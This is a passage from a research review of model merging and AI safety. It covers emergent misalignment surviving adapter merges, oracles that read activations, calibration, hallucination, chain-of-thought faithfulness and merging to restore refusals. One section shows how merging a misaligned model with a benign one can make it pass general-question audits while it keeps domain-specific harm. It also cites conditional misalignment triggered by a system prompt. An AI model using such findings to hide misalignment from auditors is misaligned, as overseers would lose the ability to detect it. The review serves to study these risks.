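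Zhou and Rodolà scored two behaviours, one emergent and one trained. The emergent score is the share of misaligned answers to eight general questions. For the trained score, they adapted the same eight questions to the fine-tuning domain. For example, the person who feels bored is now bored in a hospital. The medical questions came with the released models, and Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial ones in the same way before generating any answers. They report both scores as retention, with the base model's score set to zero.

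### Partners that share the misalignment

The medical and financial adapters of the same base model are both broadly misaligned, though each learned a different narrow harm. The table compares merging these two adapters with merging a misaligned adapter and a benign one. Figures for the first merge are percentages of the rate expected from interpolating between its two parents.

| Partner's mixing weight | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
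|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89 | 84 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78 | 51 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92 | 86 | 83 | 92 | 91 |
| Llama, benign partner | 77 | 30 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Merging two misaligned adapters preserved 83 to 96 per cent of the broad misalignment at every mixing weight tested. Merging a misaligned adapter with a benign one in equal parts preserved about 1 per cent. With the benign adapter weighted at 25 per cent, the merge preserved far less than the 75 per cent expected if misalignment were proportional to the mixing weight.

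Shared misalignment probably survives merging because the two adapters push the model's activations in a similar direction, so averaging does not cancel the push. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that differently fine-tuned models converge on similar internal representations of misalignment. They extracted a direction from one misaligned Qwen model and used it to reduce misalignment in models trained on other datasets. They also found that the match is incomplete, since a minimal adapter learned a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to the main one. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for the attention heads involved, which matters more for splicing.

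### The narrow harm lasts longer

When the misaligned model was merged with a benign one, its broad and narrow misalignment both faded, but the broad misalignment faded first. In the Qwen medical model at a mixing weight of 0.4, 10 per cent of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37 per cent of the misalignment on medical questions.

Zhou and Rodolà compared the two behaviours in all four models at seven mixing weights. The trained behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 comparisons, and the emergent one never did. The other six mostly came from very light mixing, which had hardly changed either behaviour, or from heavy mixing, which had removed both. Merging the Llama models with two other partners, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieval, again gave 22 significant gaps out of 28 and no reversals. When the judge's cut-offs for alignment and coherence were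 changed, between 19 and 22 of the original 28 gaps were significant.

The gap between how much emergent and trained behaviour survives varies widely across models. When merged with a random adapter at a mixing weight of 0.25, the Qwen medical model kept 38 per cent of the emergent behaviour and 67 per cent of the trained behaviour, while the Qwen financial model kept 87 and 88 per cent.

This matters for anyone who merges a suspect model into a benign one and then checks the result with general questions. Suppose the suspect model gave misaligned answers to 40 per cent of both general and medical questions. With the Qwen retention figures at 0.4, the merged model would give misaligned answers to 4 per cent of general questions and about 15 per cent of medical ones. An auditor who asked eight general questions once each would see no misaligned answers 72 per cent of the time, compared with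 28 per cent for eight medical questions.

The danger exists only in a middle range of mixing weights. At an equal mix of norm-matched adapters, the trained behaviour had almost disappeared too. Norm-matching also affects where that range lies. When Zhou and Rodolà merged the adapters without norm-matching, a mathematics adapter gave the same gap as before, but a 10 per cent share of the retrieval adapter eliminated both behaviours together.

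Mixing benign examples into the training data has a similar effect. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models on the same kinds of bad advice with 50 per cent ordinary chat added. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, but the narrow behaviour stayed. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on data containing 20 per cent insecure code. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3 per cent when a system prompt told it to answer as a Python string. They also trained a model on poisonous fish recipes, and it then answered badly when someone was bored on a fishing trip but not on a road trip.

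The fishing question is built much like Zhou and Rodolà's hospital question, so their "trained" score may measure broad misalignment in a familiar setting as much as the bad medical advice itself. Either way, the practical lesson is to test a merge with questions that resemble its parent models' training data.

General questions can also miss broad changes. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, then tested them on the standard eight questions and, separately, for eight harmful behaviours. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the standard questions, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18, where 1 is the largest possible increase. Models trained on a faulty mathematics dataset also scored 0.00, but their deception score rose by 0.31. They did not test merges, but their results mean that 1 per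 cent retention on the eight questions is weak evidence that a merge is harmless.

### Why the broad behaviour fades first

Zhou and Rodolà tested whether the emergent behaviour depends on many small weights that merging drowns out. They kept only part of a misaligned adapter, either its largest entries or the same number chosen at random, without merging it with anything. Each cell gives retention of the emergent behaviour, then of the trained behaviour.

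| Entries kept | Qwen, largest | Qwen, random | Llama, largest | Llama, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 82 / 94 | 48 / 67 | 115 / 105 | 36 / 59 |
| 50% | 88 / 94 | 1 / 7 | 87 / 99 | 1 / 6 |
| 25% | 74 / 86 | 0 / 0 | 57 / 80 | 0 / 1 |

The largest quarter of the entries carried most of both behaviours, which rules out the small-weights explanation. They then repeated the random test at five densities with three random seeds on both models. The trained behaviour survived better than the emergent one in all 30 cases, and the difference was significant in 24. With 60 per cent of entries kept, the trained behaviour was still at roughly 30 per cent in Qwen and 20 per cent in Llama, while the emergent one never got much above 10 per cent.

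Zhou and Rodolà conclude that the adapter stores the trained behaviour redundantly and the emergent one less so. They also argue that merging does harm by changing the direction of the update, since removing small entries is nearly harmless. Their data fit about as well with a simpler explanation, that merging weakens the adapter. Keeping a random 75 per cent of the entries also cuts the adapter's average effect to 75 per cent, unless the remaining entries are scaled up, as they are in DARE. Mixing in 25 per cent of a random adapter makes the same cut and gives similar results. Removing only small entries weakens the adapter less, because the largest entries hold much more than their share of its length. Zhou and Rodolà also report that scaling the adapter down, which leaves its direction unchanged, shifts the results the same way merging does.

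On this view, both behaviours need the adapter to reach a certain strength, and the broad one needs a stronger adapter than the narrow one. Suppose a model's score for a misaligned answer, relative to an aligned one, starts at −5. The full adapter adds 10 on medical questions and 7 on general ones, giving margins of +5 and +2. At 60 per cent strength, the margins are +1 and −0.8. Under the logistic formula used earlier for refusal, the chance of a misaligned answer falls from 99 to 73 per cent on medical questions, and from 88 to 31 per cent on general ones. The narrow behaviour therefore retains 74 per cent of its original rate and the broad one 35 per cent, even though both effects were scaled by the same factor.

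Some independent evidence supports the assumption that training affects similar questions more. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts beforehand, the more similarly fine-tuning tended to change both. In a model with nine small adapters, Soligo and colleagues found that some adapters carried misalignment specific to the training topic and the rest carried the general kind. If the two behaviours partly occupy different weights, that could also make them fade at different rates, apart from any difference in strength.

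### An ability that neither parent has

The third experiment concerns a useful behaviour. An activation oracle is a language model trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them. In one test, the oracle has to name a secret word that another model hints at but never says, a task the oracle was not trained on. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles did better at such tasks when their training was more varied.

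Zhou and Rodolà merged two oracles for Qwen3 8B, one trained to answer yes-or-no questions about activations and the other to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions. They compared the merges with an oracle trained on both tasks together. To exclude easy cases, they counted only prompts on which the base model alone did not reveal the secret word.

| Oracle | Secret words found |
|---|---|
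| Either single-task parent | at most 9.5% |
| All merges tried, including linear and TIES | 6.2% to 12.6% |
| Joint training on both tasks | 23.7% |

The best merge kept 53 per cent of the joint oracle's success at finding secret words, but 84 per cent of its performance on the yes-or-no questions, after subtracting the score expected from guessing.

To explain the shortfall, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the weighted sum of the two parents that came closest to the joint oracle, by minimising

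‖ΔW_joint − αΔW_1 − βΔW_2‖²

A weighted sum of the parents' updates could not reproduce most of the joint update. In Qwen, the best α and β reproduced 37 per cent of its squared length, and allowing different values in every module raised this only to 40 per cent. The figures for a Gemma model were 30 and 33 per cent. The parents' updates were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.08 in Qwen, so a cleverer merging rule would have had little conflict to resolve.

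That missing part scored zero when they applied it to the base model alone. When they added it gradually to the closest weighted sum, accuracy rose almost linearly from 9.7 to 23.7 per cent. Adding the whole missing part restores the joint oracle, so the endpoint was guaranteed. The steady rise is more informative, since it shows that no single threshold separates the merges from the joint oracle.

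I would expect two training runs on identical data to differ in many directions as well, however.

The 37 per cent figure is hard to interpret without a second joint oracle trained with a different random seed, which might also lie mostly outside the reach of both the parents and the first joint oracle. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that, so in this test hints in the text might reveal the word. The accuracy gap is solid for this pair of oracles, but one example does not establish that merging can never produce a behaviour that the parents lack.

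### Why TIES helps refusal and hurts here

Zhou and Rodolà also kept the adapters fixed and changed only the merging rule. Each cell gives the retention of emergent behaviour, then of trained behaviour, at the partner's stated mixing weight. Magnitude pruning drops the smallest entries before merging.

| Rule | Qwen, 0.1 | Qwen, 0.25 | Llama, 0.1 | Llama, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 85 / 85 | 36 / 57 | 63 / 82 | 25 / 53 |
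| DARE | 86 / 85 | 50 / 66 | 71 / 87 | 38 / 60 |
| Magnitude pruning | 76 / 82 | 37 / 57 | 70 / 87 | 20 / 41 |
| TIES | 48 / 66 | 19 / 44 | 39 / 65 | 20 / 29 |
| DARE-TIES | 55 / 73 | 25 / 48 | 37 / 73 | 15 / 36 |

Each cell is based on 480 answers, about a third as many as in the main comparison, so small differences mean little. But TIES and DARE-TIES clearly removed the most of both behaviours, even when the partner had a mixing weight of only 0.1. This seems to contradict the refusal results, where TIES variants often kept more refusal than plain averaging.

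The number of parents is probably part of the answer. When Kozodoi and colleagues merged five specialists, TIES probably avoided much of the dilution that plain averaging causes. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), which merges four specialists of a decision model, likewise notes that TIES gives a much larger merged update than plain averaging. In that merge, TIES at its default strength kept 64 per cent of the specialists' gains, while plain averaging kept 52 per cent. Zhou and Rodolà's linear merge already keeps nine tenths of the misaligned adapter at a mixing weight of 0.1, so TIES has very little dilution to prevent.

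The relative norms of the parents' updates probably matter as well. When TIES merges two parents, it resolves each sign conflict in favour of the larger entry, and *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that about half of the shared entries conflict when the updates are nearly unrelated. The refusal update that Choudhary and colleagues studied had a norm several times its partner's, and TIES kept its sign in most conflicts. An adapter with the same norm as its partner should keep its sign in only about half. If TIES chooses signs before applying the mixing weights, this should be true even of an adapter with a weight of 0.1.

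Two studies outside safety show how much the length of a model's update can matter in merging. In *Decouple before Integration* (2026), one parent's update was about 30 times as long as the other's, and TIES and DARE performed poorly. According to the paper, this was because the longer update overwhelmed the shorter one. *Task Alignment* (2026) found that vision models merged best when their updates were short and similar in length.

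However, the length explanation for the conflict over TIES is a conjecture. Choudhary and colleagues left a norm-matched merge to future work, Kozodoi and colleagues describe no norm-matching, and Zhou and Rodolà used linear merging for their check at natural lengths. A direct test would be to merge one refusal parent with one benign partner using TIES, with and without norm-matching, and count refusals each time.

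TIES has no consistent advantage in other safety results. In *SafeMERGE* (2025), TIES made a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics safer than linear merging did, but it performed worse in every other experiment and sometimes increased harmfulness. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024), linear merging scored highest on safety, with TIES and DARE slightly behind.

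### How far the findings reach

Zhou and Rodolà tested only merges of LoRA adapters, not of fully fine-tuned models. Full fine-tuning also changes weights that an adapter does not, such as the embeddings. The misalignment results come from two model families and two kinds of bad advice, and they depend mostly on a language model's judgement.

Emergent misalignment is also easy to mismeasure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after a handful of aligned examples, but differences in response length explained most of the recovery. The effect may also be weaker in newer models. Domingues and colleagues found little overall change in Gemma 4 31B and almost none in Qwen3.8 27B, although the adapters may have had less influence on Qwen because of its unusual architecture.

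## Honesty in merged models: calibration, hallucination and faithful explanations

Merging may affect the various properties called "honesty" differently. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) measures calibration in merged models. *MergeHEIR* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts hallucinations, or invented details, in descriptions of images. Yang and colleagues' "honesty" score is a count of hallucinations in text.

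An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether the explanation seems coherent to a reader. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) merged models trained for different measures of faithfulness.

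Honesty, in its most familiar sense, means saying what one believes. Researchers can test a model for this by asking a question neutrally, asking it again with a prompt that rewards a different answer, and checking whether the answer changes. A model that lies fails this test, and so does a sycophantic model, which agrees with a user who is wrong. None of these four merging studies tests for lying or sycophancy, or checks whether a merged model admits that it does not know something. Their results are a poor substitute for such tests, because a model can repeat a myth it believes, and a well-calibrated model can still lie.

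### Calibration between a pretrained model and its assistant

Hu and colleagues merged pretrained models with their official instruction-tuned versions, mostly from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families and with up to 27 billion parameters. One parent is therefore the base model of the other. They measured expected calibration error, which researchers usually compute by sorting a model's answers into bins by confidence:

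ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 92 per cent confidence, and gets 34 right, its calibration error is 0.58. Confidence in these tests is the probability the model assigns to a multiple-choice option, so the tests do not show whether the model expresses doubt in words.

A model can have a low calibration error even when most of its answers are wrong. The pretrained Gemma 3 1B answered 11.2 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question, barely better than guessing. Its calibration error was only 0.07 because its confidence was also low.

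Instruction tuning made every model badly overconfident. On MMLU-Pro, calibration error rose from between 0.02 and 0.07 in the seven pretrained models to between 0.33 and 0.66 in their instruction-tuned versions. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40 per cent to over 90.

Merging reversed part of this. The table shows accuracy and calibration error on MMLU-Pro for SLERP merges of two models, along with their scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format and length. Linear merging gave almost the same results for Gemma.

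| Mixing weight of the assistant | Gemma 3 12B, accuracy | Gemma, error | Gemma, IFEval | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Llama, error | Llama, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 32.7 | 0.059 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.173 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 0.052 | 18.9 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 36.5 | 0.049 | 23.7 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 37.5 | 0.054 | 28.8 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 37.7 | 0.064 | 39.2 |
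| 1 (assistant) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 37.7 | 0.191 | 73.0 |

All nine Gemma merges were more accurate and better calibrated than the assistant, but none was as well calibrated as the pretrained model. The merges with mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.7 were more accurate than either parent. Hu and colleagues report that merging improved the accuracy of the two largest Gemma models by more than four points over the assistant. The gain was about two points over the pretrained model, which was the more accurate parent on this test.

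The suggested default mixing weight of 0.5 is a good choice only for a model that answers knowledge questions. At 0.5, the Gemma merge kept about half of what instruction tuning had added to its IFEval score, and its accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.8 to 43.0 per cent. A weight of 0.9 kept nearly all of Gemma's instruction following and still removed about a fifth of its calibration error. In Llama, the same weight removed most of the calibration error but also about half of the instruction following.

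When the mix was extended past the assistant to a weight of 1.5, Gemma's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell to 29.5 per cent and its calibration error rose to 0.608. Jain and colleagues had some success strengthening refusal by extending the safety update, but extending the whole instruction-tuning update would probably damage both knowledge and calibration.

### The risk to refusal

Hu and colleagues did not measure refusal at any of these mixing weights, but they ran two other safety tests on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. On ToxiGen, a hate speech test where higher scores are safer, Gemma's score fell from 86.4 for the assistant to 58.2 at a mixing weight of 0.9, and Qwen's fell from 82.8 to 58.1. The pretrained Gemma scored 43.2 and the pretrained Qwen scored 60.3. Moving one tenth of the way back to the pretrained model therefore lost most of Gemma's improvement and all of Qwen's.

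A drop that sudden might reflect a threshold like the one for refusal, or a difference in how the researchers prompted the merges and the assistants. The test may also be too crude to rank the merges, since Gemma's score stayed at 43.2 or 43.3 from the pretrained model to the midpoint. Scores barely changed on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. This is unsurprising because that knowledge comes from pretraining.

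Hu and colleagues argue that no merge is less safe than the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. Their ToxiGen scores do not quite support this, since all nine Qwen merges scored one to three points below pretrained Qwen. A more serious problem is that a merge follows instructions much better than a pretrained model, so a merge that has lost its refusals could be considerably more useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

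Peng and colleagues interpolated between the weights of pretrained Llama 2 and its chat version, and found that the attack success rate stayed flat near the chat end. Moving a chat model's weights slightly back towards the pretrained ones might therefore improve calibration without weakening refusal, but these results don't show whether that holds for Gemma or Qwen.

Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by a constant, is a safer option for developers who only want better calibration. Hu and colleagues object that it needs labelled examples for each task and cannot improve accuracy, because it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. The unchanged ranking is an advantage for safety, because a model that always picks the most likely token will give exactly the same refusals as before.

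Merging has benefits that temperature scaling lacks. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers groups of people give, the best merge scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the assistant and 7.7 for the pretrained model.

### Invented details in vision-language models

Moving a model back towards its base improved calibration, but Li and colleagues found that a more common kind of merge, which combines several specialists, increased hallucination. Their four specialists were versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. One was trained on charts, one on geometry, one on reading text in images, and one on general visual questions. They merged the specialists with eight methods and tested the merged models on AMBER, where the hallucination rate is the share of image descriptions that mention something not in the picture.

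| | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the specialists | 33.5% | 20.8% |
| Average of the eight merges | 54.4% | 25.4% |
| Range of the merges | 41.0–59.6% | 23.2–27.3% |
| Average after correction | 22.2% | 21.1% |

Every merge hallucinated more than the specialists did on average. The increase was 21 points for the smaller model and less than five for the larger one. A merge can exceed the specialists' average and still hallucinate less than the worst of them, so a comparison with each specialist would give stronger evidence of damage.

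The measured hallucination rate also depends on the test. Among the 3B merges, the method with the lowest rate on AMBER (41.0 per cent) had the highest rate (40.3 per cent) on Object HalBench, another test of image descriptions. A developer who used only one of these tests to choose a merging method could pick the one that performs worst on the other.

The specialists share a frozen vision encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into activations. Merging leaves the encoded image unchanged, so the fault must lie in how the language layers use it. Li and colleagues suggest that each specialist's layers learned to use the image in a coordinated way, and that merging disrupts this coordination, so the merged model relies more on what usually appears in such pictures. This is plausible, but they present it as an interpretation and do not test it directly.

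Their correction is a round of training after the merge. It uses 10,000 pairs of answers about images, one accurate (y⁺) and one containing a hallucination (y⁻). For an answer y to question x about image I, they define a score relative to the original merge:

s(y) = β log[ π_θ(y | x, I) / π_merged(y | x, I) ]

where π is the probability a model gives to the answer and β is a constant. The main part of the loss is −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function, so training raises the accurate answer relative to the other one. A second term rewards the model for preferring the accurate answer more strongly when it sees the whole image than when part of it is masked. A third stops the accurate answer from becoming less likely.

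Such training could overwrite the specialists' skills. To prevent this, Li and colleagues ran 500 examples from each specialist field through the merge and recorded the activations entering each layer as the columns of a matrix H. The eigenvectors of HHᵀ with large eigenvalues are the directions that those tasks use most. The method keeps only directions whose eigenvalue is below 0.05 per cent of the largest one, and every five training steps it projects the accumulated weight change ΔW onto them. If P is the projection, α the cut-off and σ_max the largest eigenvalue, the change in the layer's output on the recorded activations is bounded by

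‖ΔW P H‖² ≤ α σ_max ‖ΔW P‖²

The AMBER hallucination rate fell in all 24 comparisons, covering eight merging methods on each of the two Qwen models and InternVL3.5 8B. Average performance in the specialist fields hardly changed for the smaller Qwen model and fell by about 0.3 points for the other two. Without the projection, hallucination rates were similar but specialist performance fell by a further 1.64 points for Qwen 7B and 1.34 for InternVL, so the projection prevents a modest loss.

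The drop on AMBER probably overstates the improvement. AMBER counts a whole description as a hallucination if it contains one invented object, so a model can lower its rate by writing less. When GPT-4 judged individual sentences instead, the share containing hallucinations fell by only about three percentage points, and for the 3B merges it was still 26 per cent. The corrected 3B merges also hallucinated much less on AMBER than the specialists, so the training evidently reduces hallucination in general rather than specifically repairing damage from merging.

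### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together

Yang and colleagues also scored their merged and jointly trained models for helpfulness and honesty. The honesty score is the percentage of 500 prompts from the HaluEval-Wild dataset for which GPT-4 found no hallucination in the model's answer. With 500 prompts, each score has a margin of error of about four points.

The table compares the starting assistants with the best of three joint-training recipes, a plain average, and RESM, Yang and colleagues' merging method. RESM splits each layer's task vector into components by singular value decomposition, then keeps more components in layers where most weights barely moved. Harmlessness is the mean of the safety and over-refusal scores. The average scores are recalculated from the individual benchmark scores because some published averages for joint training on Llama do not match those scores.

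| | Llama, helpful | Llama, honest | Llama, harmless | Mistral, helpful | Mistral, honest | Mistral, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assistant | 58.8 | 53.5 | 59.1 | 41.7 | 62.2 | 76.4 |
| Best joint training | 60.1 | 55.6 | 71.1 | 42.5 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 66.6 | 42.4 | 60.6 | 77.2 |
| RESM | 59.7 | 58.2 | 79.6 | 43.1 | 61.5 | 82.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging balances the three aims better than joint training. They base this on the average relative gain over the starting assistant, which for Llama was 15.0 per cent with RESM and 10.2 per cent with the best joint training. More than three quarters of RESM's gain came from harmlessness, and all of the harmlessness gain came from fewer needless refusals. The over-refusal score, where higher is better, rose from 27.0 to 69.3, which is a real improvement for users, but the safety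 score fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.9.

Honesty fell more often than helpfulness or harmlessness. Yang and colleagues also trained models on three batches of preference data in succession and repeated the merges, for 52 in total. Compared with the starting assistant, honesty was lower in 37 merges, helpfulness in 10 and combined harmlessness in none. All 26 Mistral merges were less honest than the original Mistral, although many of the differences are within the margin of error.

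Merging itself was probably not the main cause. In the first experiment, where each parent learned from different data, some of the Mistral parents had already become less honest before merging. The one trained for helpfulness and harmlessness scored 50.6, down from 62.2, while the one trained for honesty alone scored 65.2. The plain-average merge scored 60.6, slightly above the five parents' mean of 59.3. The plain-average Llama merge scored 57.8, higher than any of its parents. Across both models, 19 of the 26 merges in this experiment scored above their parents' mean.

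Li and colleagues found the opposite. Their specialists had learned different visual tasks, whereas these parents had all learned to give preferred answers to general requests. Merging may do more damage when a behaviour depends on coordination between layers that each parent has set up differently, as Li and colleagues propose for images. But the tests also differ, and no study has tested both kinds of parent on the same measure of hallucination.

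### Explanations that match the computation

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Sun and colleagues test whether the answer depends on this reasoning by changing it and measuring how far the probability of the original answer drops. They cut the reasoning short (early answering), insert a mistake, or replace all of it with meaningless filler. If the probability drops a lot, the reasoning counts as faithful, because the model was using it. They also paraphrase the reasoning, which should leave the probability unchanged, so the ideal score on that test is zero.

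Each test had its own LoRA adapter, trained on pairs of more and less faithful chains of thought. The adapters were then merged two at a time by adding their task vectors. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Early answering | Added mistake | Filler | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
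| Trained for early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Trained for filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Trained for paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |
| Early answering + filler | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |
| Early answering + paraphrasing | 0.257 | 0.187 | 0.283 | −0.032 |

All six possible merges beat both parents on the first three tests, often by a wide margin. On early answering, the best merge improved by 0.256, while its parents improved by 0.027 and 0.047. Sun and colleagues attribute this to synergy between the objectives. A simpler possibility is that each adapter had moved the model only a short way in a useful direction, and adding two similar task vectors moved it further. Scaling a single adapter's task vector to the length of the merged one would show which explanation is right.

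Every merge did worse than the original model on paraphrasing, even the merge of the early-answering and paraphrasing adapters, each of which had improved the score by itself. Sun and colleagues suspect that training for paraphrasing changes the weights in a different direction from the other three objectives, so that adding its task vector acts more like subtraction. But merges without that adapter got worse too. All of these results would make sense if merging made the answer more sensitive to the written reasoning, since even a harmless rewording would then shift the answer's probability more. The effect is small, at most 0.06 compared with gains of up to 0.26 on the other tests.

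The reasoning in these merged models has more influence on the answer, which might help a developer who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, but the model can still use information that the text leaves out. Sun and colleagues also test faithfulness inside the model, by removing the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the weights and checking whether the answer changes. In models trained for a single objective, they found that training for faithfulness on either the text test or the weights test usually improved the other, though less reliably when the training targeted the text. The merging scores above come only from changes to the text, so they are weak evidence that a merged model's explanations describe its computation.

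## Merging used to keep or restore safety

Fine-tuning an assistant on harmless data can weaken its refusals, and Guo and colleagues saw this after only 100 examples. Developers can mix safety examples into the training data, but they rarely have the data that originally aligned the model, and substitutes may be of lower quality. Another way to repair the damage is to merge the fine-tuned model with one that still refuses. The methods below differ in which of the refusing model's weights they use and how strongly they apply them.

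### Moving back towards the aligned model

The simplest method interpolates between two versions of the same model. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned several aligned models (assistants with safety training) and then mixed the old and new weights:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_aligned + λ θ_tuned

This equals the assistant plus λ times the fine-tuning task vector, so Springer and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of safety proportional to λ².

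The researchers used LoRA to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on four tasks, with three random seeds each. They tried nine values of λ and kept the one that scored best on held-out task examples. They then used the WildGuard classifier to assess the models' answers to harmful requests from AdvBench and from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 requests in 11 categories. The table gives the results for Llama, whose original attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 1.2 per cent.

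| Training data | Task score, assistant | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, merged | Attack success, fine-tuned | Attack success, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Medical conversations | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Code | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Tool use | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 3.5% | 2.4% |

Medical training weakened safety the most, raising the attack success rate on AdvBench from 0 to 30.1 per cent. Merging lowered it to 0.3 per cent. The merged Llama models also did slightly better than the fine-tuned ones on all four tasks and recovered most of the instruction-following ability lost in fine-tuning.

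Llama's recovery is the most impressive, partly because it had the most safety to recover. Fine-tuned Gemma never answered more than 6 per cent of HEx-PHI requests harmfully. Qwen gained little because the original assistant already answered 9.1 per cent of them harmfully. Qwen's rate was 8.1 per cent after tool-use training and rose to 9.4 per cent when the trained model was merged with the assistant. Interpolation moves a model towards the assistant's faults as well as its refusals, a risk that Farn and colleagues acknowledge.

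The method needs no safety data to compute the merge, but it may need some to choose λ. SLERP and linear merging should give almost identical results for models this close together, but the SLERP merge of the medical Llama had an attack success rate of 24.3 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for the linear merge. The most likely reason is that choosing λ with medical examples gave a different value for each merge. The SLERP merge scored 57.9 on the medical task and the linear merge 57.4, so choosing λ for a half-point gain may have increased harmful answers sixfold. Hammoud and colleagues avoided this risk by including refusals in their search for mixing weights.

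As controls, Farn and colleagues tried dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting that, like merging, need no safety data. Neither protected refusal reliably, and weight decay raised the rate of harmful responses from the reasoning-trained Llama from 12.4 to 30.7 per cent. They tested only plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, because they were studying damage from ordinary training.

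### Adding an alignment vector

Many domain experts started from a pretrained model and never learned to refuse, so they have no earlier, safer version to return to. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, take the missing safety training from a sibling. Their method, MergeAlign, adds two task vectors to the shared pretrained model θ:

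θ_merged = θ + (θ_expert − θ) + (θ_assistant − θ)

Both vectors keep their full length, and mixing weights below 1 gave worse results.

The experts were versions of Llama 3 8B trained on medicine and on finance, and the assistant was Llama 3 8B Instruct. Llama Guard 3 judged the safety of answers to 3,021 BeaverTails prompts, and the table gives the percentage it labelled safe. Preference training here means training the expert with LoRA using ORPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

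| Model | Medicine, task | Medicine, safe answers | Finance, task | Finance, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | 61.4 | 67.8 | 74.5 | 79.7 |
| Assistant | 58.1 | 99.3 | 70.8 | 99.3 |
| Expert with preference training | 59.8 | 81.5 | 74.1 | 83.7 |
| SLERP merge | 62.2 | 95.5 | 73.2 | 96.3 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 | 74.1 | 99.7 |

MergeAlign matched the assistant model's safety and almost matched the expert models' average task scores. The BeaverTails scores understate the safety gain, since even the pretrained model scored 70.9. On 659 red-team prompts, which separate the models better, the medical expert model answered safely 29.7 per cent of the time and the merged model 98.3 per cent.

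Scores on individual tests shifted more than the task averages. In finance, the merged model scored nine points higher than the expert on one sentiment test but seven points lower on ConvFinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports. That loss would not be minimal for a bank that needed those calculations.

The pretrained model plus the alignment vector is the assistant, so MergeAlign's formula adds an entire domain vector to the assistant. Interpolation does the same at λ = 1, where Farn's medical Llama had lost many of its refusals. The difference in results is puzzling, but it may come from where the domain training started. Training an assistant on new data can weaken its refusals, while a pretrained model has few refusals to weaken. Nobody has tested this explanation by training both kinds of model on the same data.

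Thakkar and colleagues also tested stronger versions of their preference training, in case the original was too weak a comparison for merging. Training all the medical expert's weights instead of an adapter raised its safety score from 81.5 to 89.6, and using a better safety dataset with the adapter raised it to 86.1. They did not report a result for the two changes combined. The comparison still gives merging an advantage, because the alignment vector contains all of Meta's post-training, while the preference runs used about 7,000 examples.

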